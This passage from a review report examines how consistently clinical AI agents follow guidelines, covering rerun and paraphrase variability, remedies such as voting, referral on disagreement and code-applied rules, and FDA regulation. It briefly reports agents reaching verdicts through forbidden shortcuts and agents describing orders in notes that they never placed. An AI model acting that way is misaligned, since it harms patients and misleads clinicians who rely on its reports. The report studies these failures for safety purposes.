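|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 15.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 31.1% |

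Depending on the system, between 48% and 64% of the wrong verdicts came from cases where it gave the same wrong verdict every time. Repeating the query would not reveal those errors, but a second or third attempt could expose many of the others, which came from cases where the verdict varied. The paper's conclusion that the systems are mostly "stably wrong" and that repeating a query will not reveal the error is therefore too strong.

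All five systems were least reliable on cases where the right verdict was one of the two kinds of "cannot tell". In the main test, all 16 systems were more likely to give a definite verdict when the right one was "cannot tell" than to answer "cannot tell" when the record supported a definite verdict. An agent that places orders would make the equivalent error if it treated a patient whose potassium result was missing.

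Agents sometimes reached the correct verdict without following the rules for reaching it. Clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts for each kind of audit, such as ruling out an abdominal infection without testing the abdominal fluid. Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when verdicts reached through these shortcuts were not counted as correct. A guideline may require specific checks as well as a specific decision, and repeated runs could agree on the decision but skip different checks.

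The reference answers are a weakness because three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set most of them by majority vote, and the same three had the highest average accuracy of the five systems in the repeated test. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority verdicts they checked, but they saw the models' reports first. The ranking of the systems is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that they all varied.

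*ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an average score that stays stable while the answers change. The agent searches a patient's record to predict events such as the next diagnosis, the next drug or death in intensive care. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on 1,800 questions about written records and 989 that also involved chest X-rays. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the agent's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

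On the written records, the average F1 over the five runs was 59.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Yet only 81% of questions got the same score in all five runs, and 71% got the same full set of answers. With X-rays, the average was 62.4 and the standard deviation 0.4, but only 70.5% of questions got the same score in every run. The answers matched on only 30% of the X-ray questions, partly because the agent worded the same finding differently.

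The researchers also had the same model answer in a single step from a prepared selection of evidence. Its scores then stayed the same for 84.5% of the written-record questions and 73% of the X-ray questions. Searching the record made the results slightly less repeatable, as one would expect from a longer process, but raised average F1 by 2 to 3 points.

The reference answer to these questions is what happened to the patient, so they do not measure guideline compliance. If the doctor departed from a guideline, an agent that predicted this correctly would get full marks.

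### The missing experiment

No published study of clinical agents appears to combine different wordings with repeated runs and score the resulting actions against a guideline. The studies that come closest each leave something out:

| Study | Runs per task | Wordings per task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 5 at each temperature | 1 | Whether the task was correct, and whether the orders changed |
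| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Whether the agent passed every checkpoint |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Whether the agent completed the case under the handbook's rules |
| Chatrath and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Whether the audit verdict was correct |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | 1 | Whether the prediction matched the record |

Studies outside medicine have tested agents on paraphrases. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) covers 29 types of paraphrase and warns that an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into its later actions. It also notes that most research on wording has used single questions and answers. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with both paraphrases and repeated runs, using airline customer service and general research questions.

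Combining separate studies cannot fill the gap, because the medical evidence on wording comes mostly from models that answer questions, and the evidence on repeated runs comes from agents with different tasks and models. The wording may also affect how much an agent's behavior varies between runs. In the invented example with 20 runs and four wordings, a study would have found the agent perfectly stable if it used only the first wording and very unstable if it used only the last.

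The experiment would not be especially large. Running four wordings of each of the 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times would take 1,000 runs per model and temperature, as many as the whole rerun experiment. Longer tasks cost more. χ-Bench runs cost an average of $6.47 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.29 with GPT-5.5, so the same design on its 75 tasks would take 1,500 runs and cost about $9,700 or $1,900, respectively. Clinicians would also have to check the paraphrases and define the permitted actions for each patient, which would probably take more effort than running the agent.

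## Ways to make decisions more stable

For a protocol with an explicit threshold, the most reliable remedy is to have the model collect the facts and ordinary code apply the rule. Giving the model the guideline text also helps substantially. Lower temperature, voting and training for consistency all reduce variation, but each can make an agent repeat a wrong decision more often. Few of the tests involved orders in a health record and many used small models, so the direction of an effect is usually more trustworthy than its size.

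### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces the variation that comes from random sampling, and it is free wherever the supplier allows it. It does not make an agent less sensitive to prompt wording. In Alkaeed and colleagues' tests, rewording the prompt changed models' answers even without random sampling.

A lower temperature also makes wrong answers more repeatable. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports repeated trials on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. At a temperature of 1.0, the medical model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B almost always gave the same right answer on 48% of the questions and the same wrong answer on 13%. At 0.3, these figures rose to 66% and 23%. About a third of the gain in consistency came from wrong answers, and average accuracy rose only from 69% to 72%.

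If one doctor's wording makes the agent slightly more likely to stop than to order potassium, a temperature of zero could make it stop every time. A hospital should test the wordings that produce the lowest compliance at several temperatures before choosing the lowest one.

### Choosing prompts for stability

The easiest way to reduce variation from wording is to use prewritten requests. A button labelled "potassium protocol" can send the same tested request every time. Doctors will still type some requests themselves, so the agent's standing instructions also need to work with many wordings.

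Developers usually tune a prompt for accuracy alone. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, tuned it for accuracy and stability together, with a loop that works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a set of labelled examples and record its accuracy.
2. Have a model paraphrase the prompt, run the paraphrases, and record the flip rate, which here is the share of answers that change.
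3. Collect the examples that the model got wrong and those on which its answer changed.
4. Show these failures to a model and ask it for new candidate prompts.
5. Score each candidate, keep the best one if it beats the current prompt, and start again.

The score of a prompt P is

J(P) = a × accuracy − b × flip rate

where a and b are weights. The team compared a loop that counted only accuracy (b = 0) with one that weighted both equally (a = b = 0.5). They used three tasks: judging whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, judging whether clinicians would accept a model's response, and extracting the subtype of multiple sclerosis from notes. Each figure below is an average over three repeats of the loop on 50 examples.

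| Task and model | Accuracy: tuned for accuracy | Accuracy: tuned for both | Flip rate: tuned for accuracy | Flip rate: tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart support, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 78.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Chart support, Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% | 52.7% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| Chart support, GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% | 64.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Response check, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
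| Response check, Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% | 57.3% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| Response check, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% | 53.3% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Subtype, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 84.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Subtype, Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% | 68.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| Subtype, GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% | 88.0% | 17.1% | 15.6% |

Counting stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine rows, by about 7 percentage points on average over all nine. It also lowered accuracy in seven rows, and by about 4 points on average. The loop appears to have chosen prompts using the same 50 examples that produced these figures, so the gains on new cases could be smaller.

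The second row has the largest drop in flip rate, but Llama-4 Maverick ended with only 52.7% of its answers right on a yes-or-no task. If half the correct answers were "yes", a prompt that made the model always say "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.50 and a flip rate of 0, for a score of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The prompt tuned for both accuracy and flip rate also scores 0.25, while the one tuned for accuracy alone scores 0.16. Weighting accuracy and flip rate equally can therefore give a high score to a prompt that makes the model ignore the patient. A hospital could avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy, or by choosing the prompt with the highest compliance under its worst wording.

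Choosing a different prompt sometimes makes decisions more stable without reducing accuracy. Candidate prompts for Llama 3 70B with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, so a developer with several good prompts can pick the most stable one.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues reworded the standing instructions because they worried that different teams would edit a shared prompt. In a hospital that locks those instructions, the doctors' requests vary instead. The same loop should work if the tester paraphrases the requests and looks for the standing instructions that work best across all of them. With 50 cases, each run with the original request and three paraphrases, scoring a candidate prompt takes 200 runs, but the chosen prompt needs no extra runs per patient.

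### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Developers can also change the model itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a small Google model that reads medical images, on 500 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They trained only a small set of added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's total, to minimise

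loss = inconsistency + λ × inaccuracy

The first term measures how much the model's yes and no probabilities differ between the two wordings. The second term, weighted by λ, rises when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They set λ to 1.

Without the second term, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing. With both terms, the number of questions whose answer flipped fell from 23 to 7 out of 158, while the number answered correctly fell from 133 to 130. On X-rays from a Spanish collection not used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

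These are good results for so little training, but the 158 questions were probably more fragile than most, since the paper reports a flip rate of only 0.16% of paraphrase pairs for the wider benchmark. The training also requires the model's weights and a set of correct answers. The study did not test whether the benefit extends to placing orders, where the agent has to choose among many actions over several steps.

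One example counts against the conjecture that nearly all unstable answers have close to even odds. MedGemma favoured "yes" by odds of more than 6,000 to 1 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), but slightly favoured "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image.

### Majority voting

Another approach is to run the agent several times and take the most common decision. If each run complies with probability p, the probability that at least three of five comply is

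10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each of five independent samples has an 80% chance of complying with the guideline, the majority vote complies about 94% of the time (0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, for three, four or five compliant samples). At 40% per sample, it complies about 32% of the time (0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010). Voting raises compliance when the per-sample rate is above 50% and lowers it when the rate is below 50%.

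In the invented potassium test, the agent complied in 100%, 100%, 80% and 40% of runs under the four wordings. Majority voting over five runs would change these to 100%, 100%, 94% and 32%, raising mean compliance only from 80% to 81%. Under the worst wording, the agent would look more consistent because it would omit the potassium more often.

The gain from voting also depends on how failures are spread across patients. If an agent always complies for four patients in five and never for the fifth, its compliance rate stays at 80% with voting.

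Real models often repeat their errors in this way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of a set of hard science questions. Neither the level of agreement nor the uncertainty of the token probabilities could predict which questions to leave out of the vote. Longer reasoning may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without written-out reasoning, and found that repeated samples were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer when the models reasoned.

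Voting reduces variation from sampling more than variation from wording. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested tool-using agents on the same requests in different languages. A five-way vote raised agreement between repeated runs in the same language by 7 to 8 percentage points, and agreement across languages by about 5. Translation changes a prompt more than paraphrasing does, but the same pattern seems likely for paraphrases because all the runs in a vote use the same wording.

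Software could instead reword the doctor's request and take a majority vote across the versions. If the agent runs once with each of the wordings under which it complies 100%, 80% and 40% of the time, at least two of the three runs comply with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%. This is far better than repeating the worst wording, but it works only if most wordings are good. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 exam questions, so voting across those styles could not correct these answers.

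Taking a majority vote across runs is harder when the agent places orders. The runs have to propose orders without submitting them, since five runs that each order 40 milliequivalents (mEq) would give the patient 200 mEq. The runs may also disagree too much to produce a majority. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two runs of a small Llama agent at temperature 0.7 produced different orders 78% of the time.

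### Groups of agents

Agents can also discuss a case before they decide. In *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) built groups of ten small models, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Three agents reason about the case, three look up evidence, two check for safety problems, and two weigh the arguments and decide. They compared these groups with single models of about 70 billion parameters on medical exam questions and difficult diagnostic cases.

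The groups' scores varied less from run to run. When the team changed the temperature, the standard deviation over five runs on exam questions was 3.2 points for the single Llama model and 1.2 for the Llama group. On the diagnostic cases, it was 5.1 for the single model and 1.9 for the group. Training the group further together lowered its standard deviation to below 0.5 on both. The agents also answered more exam questions correctly when they discussed them (84.6%) than when they voted (74.8%).

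These figures seem to describe the spread of the overall score, which can hide changes in individual decisions, as it did for Wu and colleagues' record-searching agent. The comparison may also make the groups look better than they are, because the single Llama model got only 59.8% of the exam questions right. In tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, a medical model with 8 billion parameters scored 72% on a sample from the same source.

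A group of models took 59 to 64 seconds per case, about twice as long as a single large model, and used roughly a quarter more computation. But it needed 80 to 97 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 130 for the single model, which could matter to a hospital that runs models on its own machines.

### When disagreement should go to a clinician

Disagreement between runs is often more useful as a warning than as a vote. Suppose the software runs the agent three times, goes ahead only if all three runs agree, and otherwise refers the case to a clinician. If every noncompliant run makes the same mistake, such as omitting the orders, the outcomes are:

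| Method | Compliance per run | Compliant | Unnoticed error | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 80% | 20% | none |
| Majority of five | 80% | 94% | 6% | none |
| Three runs, refer unless unanimous | 80% | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| One run | 40% | 40% | 60% | none |
| Majority of five | 40% | 32% | 68% | none |
| Three runs, refer unless unanimous | 40% | 6% | 22% | 72% |

Referral reduces unnoticed errors under both the good wording and the bad one, but an agent that refers half its cases may save clinicians no time. Referral becomes practical when the agent's compliance is already high. An agent with 98% compliance would refer about 6% of cases and miss almost no errors, provided that its failures occur at random. If it always fails for the same 2% of patients, referral would catch none of those errors.

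*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared majority voting with answering only when all runs agree, using general questions that take several steps of research. Majority voting over three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. For three of the four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. An early mistake often led every run to the same wrong answer, and 61% of Claude's errors were wrong answers that it repeated consistently.

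The most relevant medical evidence comes from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen cancer doctors traced the records of 121 lung cancer patients through the US national guideline, taking an average of 46.5 minutes per record. Six models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, then predicted each patient's path through the guideline ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The best model matched the doctors' treatment choice for only 36% of patients.

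The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict which recommendations were correct, using inputs that included how consistent a model's recommendations were and how often other models gave the same ones. Its average AUROC was 0.804 on patients held back from training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct recommendation gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Agreement between different models was the strongest signal, presumably because different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

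A score of 0.804 is good enough to decide which cases a clinician should read first, but not to let the rest through unread, because a wrong recommendation would still rank above a right one in about one pair in five. The average also includes Llama 3.3 70B, whose errors were easy to predict because it was right for only 11% of patients, as Unell and colleagues acknowledge. With DeepSeek-R1, agreement between the model's own runs predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.582. The doctors sometimes disagreed too, and 4 of the 11 records that two of them reviewed needed a meeting to settle the answer.

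*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes agreement as "graded evidence, not certification." A hospital should therefore also have clinicians check a random sample of the cases on which all the runs agreed.

A case should go to a clinician when the runs would lead to different care, for example when one orders potassium and another does not, or when the doses differ. The same applies when the runs reach the same order from different facts, such as different potassium results, since at least one of them has probably misread the record. If the runs differ only in choosing tablets or liquid, and the protocol allows both, either order can go ahead without a clinician's review.

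The clinician should see what each run relied on as well as its answer. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the same requirement five times in one day during the review of a glucose meter. Two runs reached opposite conclusions because they cited different studies in the same document, and the other three answered "cannot determine". A majority vote would have returned "cannot determine" and hidden the fact that the document contains two studies and a person needs to decide which one counts.

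### Supplying the guideline

A model that works from memory may not follow the guideline the doctor means. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which American and foreign guidelines on brain and spine imaging disagree. When the prompt named no guideline, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large each followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference.

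For each case, the team then named the American guideline in one prompt and the foreign guideline in another. They repeated this with web search on, and again with the guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows the share of answers that followed the named guideline.

| Model | Guideline | Named only | With web search | With PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | American | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| o3 | Foreign | 37% | 80% | 90% |
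| DeepSeek R1 | American | 87% | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Foreign | 30% | 50% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | American | 80% | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral Large | Foreign | 30% | 63% | 80% |

Attaching the foreign guideline worked best for every model, and naming it alone was not nearly enough. The abstract says attaching it restored accuracy to above 90% for all models, but the detailed results put Mistral at 87% overall and DeepSeek at exactly 90%. The team also switched from the companies' APIs to their public websites for the last two columns, which may explain some of the improvement. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may know foreign guidelines better, but a model cannot know a hospital's private potassium protocol unless someone supplies it.

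The study didn't measure stability, but supplying the guideline should improve it, because higher compliance leaves less room for decisions to vary. Decisions should also depend less on whether the doctor remembers to name the protocol.

However, giving a model more guidance does not always help. In one part of *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, a small model wrote treatment plans for lung cancer patients. When it received all nine sections of guidance instead of the one that applied, its score for agreement with the reference plans fell from 65.5 to 49.8. MedGUIDE's decision trees helped most models, but each question came with the right tree already chosen, whereas an agent has to find the right section first.

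A model can also misquote a guideline in front of it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by not letting the model write the answer. The model picks the relevant guideline from a list, reads it with numbered lines, and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary code then prints those lines. The model can still choose the wrong lines, but it cannot alter their text, for example by changing 40 mEq to 4 mEq.

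Three clinicians rated the answers to 96 questions about a London hospital's guidelines, including its guidance on low potassium. They judged 96% of the answers relevant. Of all the answers, 62.5% had the right amount of information, 29% included something unnecessary, 8% had a minor omission, and none had a major omission. With only 96 questions, the true rate of major omissions could still be about 3%. When the model was instead told to pick the smallest safe set of sentences, 17% of answers had a major omission, so an instruction to be brief can be dangerous.

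Line selection worked less well on longer documents. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, the models selected between 223 and 441 words, depending on the model, while the reference answers averaged 28, so a busy doctor might miss the relevant line. Ive and colleagues ran their local models at temperature zero and did not test whether rewording a question changes the selected lines, so the stability of the selection is unknown. The method also only shows the rule, and someone still has to apply it.

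### Letting code apply the rule

The potassium protocol is simple enough to run as a program. The model, or an ordinary database query, supplies the latest potassium result, the time of the sample, any doses given since, kidney function, and whether the patient can swallow. The program then works through fixed steps:

1. If there is no recent result, order a test and stop.
2. If the patient has severe kidney failure, call a doctor and stop.
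3. If the result is 3.5 or above, order no potassium and stop.
4. Otherwise, order 10 mEq for every 0.1 below 3.5, as liquid if the patient cannot swallow tablets, and order a repeat test.

Given the same facts, the program always returns the same orders, whatever the temperature or wording. The doctor's phrasing can affect only whether the agent recognises a request for the protocol and which facts it extracts.

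A program can also check an agent that makes its own decisions by comparing its orders with the record before it finishes. If the potassium is 3.1 and the agent has placed no order, the program sends the task back or alerts a doctor. This would catch the silent omissions in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment, and the orders that agents on PhysicianBench described in a note but never placed.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* tested this division of labour with a system called MedDEx, in which a model fills in a form with fixed options, code chooses the path through the guideline, and the model writes up the result. In one test, the code and a small model received the same facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct disease stage, and chose among nine treatment scenarios. The code matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans for 79.9% of patients. The model matched it for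 38.3% with only a list of scenarios and 59.5% with the guideline's rules in the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%. Adding worked examples reduced this to 35.4%, and then adding a five-way vote raised it only to 36.1%.

How much MedDEx helps depends on the task. On MEGA-CDP, a set of 7,458 cases with 440 guideline trees, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.2% for the model alone. On MedGUIDE, it scored 69.7%, compared with 68.8% for the model alone, because the rules often left several options open and the model still had to choose. MedDEx needed two model calls and 1.1 seconds per MedGUIDE case, while a multi-agent system with nearly the same accuracy needed about 21 calls and 152 seconds. All the models were small. A stronger one would probably follow written rules better, but it would still be slower and less predictable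 than code.

### What still varies

Code that receives the wrong facts will reliably produce the wrong orders. When MedDEx replaced the structured form with a free-text summary and let the model work out the stage, the same code matched the clinicians' scenario for 24.7% of patients instead of 67.0%. With that model, even the full system got the exact stage right in 27% of the English cases. For potassium, the agent might still pick up an old result of 3.8, or find a note about kidney failure on some runs and miss it on others.

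The best protection is to read facts such as laboratory results directly from the record, without using a model, when the record stores them in fixed fields. For facts that exist only in notes, voting is more useful than it is for whole decisions, because each question has few possible answers. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that runs the model several times at once, takes a majority vote on each extracted element, and passes the results to a decision tree. The cost rises with the number of runs, but the waiting time does not. The system breaks ties by taking the first answer in a sorted list, which may be acceptable for a bill, but a tie over whether a patient has kidney failure should go to a doctor.

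The code can also be wrong, and it will then repeat the same error for every patient with the same value. In most programming languages, 3.5 minus 3.1 gives slightly less than 0.4. A program that divides this by 0.1 and drops the remainder counts three steps instead of four, and orders 30 mEq for every patient at 3.1. A few test cases would expose this error, so it is much easier to find and fix than that of an agent that gets the dose wrong one time in ten.

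Longer guidelines are harder to turn into code. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert parts of the English guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 rules. Clinicians who reviewed the rules found that most were correct and that invented content was rare. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". On 20 fictional pancreatic cancer patients, the rules' recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5% against the correct ones, a measure that falls with both missed and unwanted recommendations.

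Exceptions also cause trouble, because two programmers could read the same paragraph and write programs that are each self-consistent but disagree with each other. In *MedGuideX*, one rule for diagnosing diabetes contained an exception, and giving that exception priority over the main criteria changed a reference answer in four of the six records that tested it.

Some conditions can't be reduced to a number. For example, the pancreatic guidance recommends further scans "if the diagnosis is still unclear". Code can act on that condition, but a clinician or a model has to decide whether it holds, and a model's judgement may again depend on prompt wording and random sampling. When a guideline uses the word "consider", the code should return the permitted options and leave the choice to the doctor. When a guideline doesn't cover a case, as the potassium protocol doesn't cover kidney failure,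 someone has to notice the gap before writing the program.

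## What regulators require and how stable is stable enough

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, does not appear to have set a minimum level of compliance stability. In August 2026 it published a nonbinding discussion paper that includes repeated runs and paraphrases among the things a test could cover. A hospital therefore has to choose its own limit. A sensible limit would block dangerous orders outright, cap both the average harm and the harm under the worst wording, and expire when the model, prompt or server changes.

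### Why approval depends on stable behaviour

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This approach assumes that an unchanged device will keep behaving as it did when its maker tested it, which works well for an infusion pump that should deliver the same dose next year unless it breaks. But an unchanged agent can pass its test and omit the potassium the next day, because the test covered only some of the prompt wordings and runs that will occur on the ward.

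Patients with the same condition should also get the same standard of care. If two patients have a potassium of 3.1 and no relevant differences, nobody could justify leaving one untreated because her doctor typed "look up" instead of "check". It is still fair for their orders to differ where the protocol allows a choice.

Stability also matters when something goes wrong and an investigator has to establish what the record contained, what text the model received and what the agent did. Rerunning the agent is not enough because it may act differently, so the hospital has to store the full prompt, the model version, the settings, the replies from the record system and the orders. Even then, if the agent omits potassium in one of 20 runs with the same prompt, the investigator can show what happened but may find no reason why it happened to this patient.

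### When an agent counts as a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes from that definition software that supports a health professional's decisions, if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The table applies them to two versions of the potassium agent. The verdicts are inferences from the guidance, which does not discuss such an agent.

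| Condition for exclusion | Agent drafts orders for a doctor to sign | Agent places orders itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Meets it | Meets it |
| Works with medical information | Meets it | Meets it |
| Supports a professional's decision without directing it | Doubtful if it proposes one specific treatment | Probably fails |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation | Can meet it if there is time to review | Probably fails |

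The top two rows are fairly clear because the FDA uses potassium as an example. Software that turns the chemical response of a blood sample into a potassium level is a device. A level of 4.0 already in the health record is medical information, which software excluded from the device definition may use.

The condition about supporting a decision is harder to apply. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a specific treatment directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The potassium protocol fixes the dose, so an agent that drafts the order might fall under this exception.

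The answer also depends on urgency. The FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning when making a critical, time-sensitive decision. A doctor can usually spend a few minutes reviewing it for a patient at 3.1, but perhaps not for one whose level is low enough to threaten the heart. Whether the rules cover an agent could therefore depend on which patients its maker intends it for.

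The FDA guidance addresses stability only indirectly. It recommends describing the validation studies so that a professional can see the software's limits, including groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or "highly variable". A tester might reasonably extend this to prompt wording and expect a developer to disclose any phrasing under which compliance drops, although the FDA's example is about patients.

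A doctor's signature protects patients less than it seems to, because a doctor who signs the agent's drafts reviews only the orders that exist. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for a March 2026 FDA event, describes two errors people make when they rely too heavily on software: they may follow bad advice, or they may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. If the agent omits a potassium order without flagging it, the doctor may make the second error. A hospital can make such omissions visible by also giving the doctor a list of patients with a low result and no order.

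### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper of August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use generative AI, including language models. The agency states on the paper's official page that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not specify what evidence manufacturers will need. The comment period ended on October 19, and *GenAI*, from the society of regulatory professionals RAPS, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, key guidance took several years.

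The most detailed account of the proposed tests is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, so it has an interest in how the rules turn out. It lists ten areas that a test could cover, including these four:

| Area | What a test would examine | Potassium example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs, long conversations | Whether both orders appear under every wording |
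| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions | Whether the agent uses the 3.5 threshold |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions | 40 mEq, and not 4 or 400 |
| Agent skills | Noticing tool errors, stopping for a person before irreversible actions | What the agent does when the server rejects an order |

Testing compliance stability requires combining the first row with the others. A developer that tests each area separately could show good knowledge of guidelines under one wording and good robustness on questions that no guideline covers, yet miss that its agent follows the potassium protocol only when asked in a certain way. A tester who wants to anticipate the FDA should therefore run the guideline cases under several wordings, several times each.

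The law firm WSGR says the FDA wants to assess the device as configured for real use, because prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and the user interface all affect performance. The test would therefore have to use the finished product, and a supplier's benchmark scores for the underlying model would not be enough.

How much testing a product needs would depend on its risk, which the paper plots on two axes: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics reports an example in which prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The potassium protocol is hard to place at a single point on this grid because omitting a repeat test is usually a minor lapse, but giving potassium to a patient with kidney failure could be fatal. Covington notes that the paper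 does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more basic objection. A manufacturer is supposed to derive its pass marks from a statement of what the device must do, and the paper does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. For an agent that follows a guideline, the statement could require the agent's orders to be among the permitted actions in at least a given share of runs, under every tested wording. Such a statement would be much harder to write for a device that chats freely about symptoms, because nobody can list all the acceptable replies.

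The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model and that monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. Both points are right, but the first patients would bear the extra risk. The trade seems reasonable for failures that staff can correct, such as a missing repeat test, but it is a bad one for a tenfold overdose, which monitoring would detect only after a patient had received it. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

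### Rules for planned and unplanned changes

A manufacturer that changes an approved device often needs to make a new submission to the FDA. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes in advance and how the manufacturer would assess them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on writing such plans for AI devices. The FDA still intends to finalise separate guidance on managing AI-enabled device software over its whole life.

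The definition of a change plan does not require a stability test, but one would fit well. The plan could state that the manufacturer will adopt each new model version only after rerunning the same patients under the same wordings and meeting the same limits, and will keep using the old version if the new one fails.

Changes by an outside supplier are harder to plan for because the manufacturer may not know about them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect updates to models they do not control. It is considering a range of responses to such changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible safeguards. A contract that fixes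 the model version and requires notice of any update would help, but it would not reveal a change of server hardware unless it also required notice of that.

### A product built around a fixed protocol

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. The closest example is UpDoc, which Innolitics reports the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a "deterministic protocol", supervised by a clinician. Yet in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

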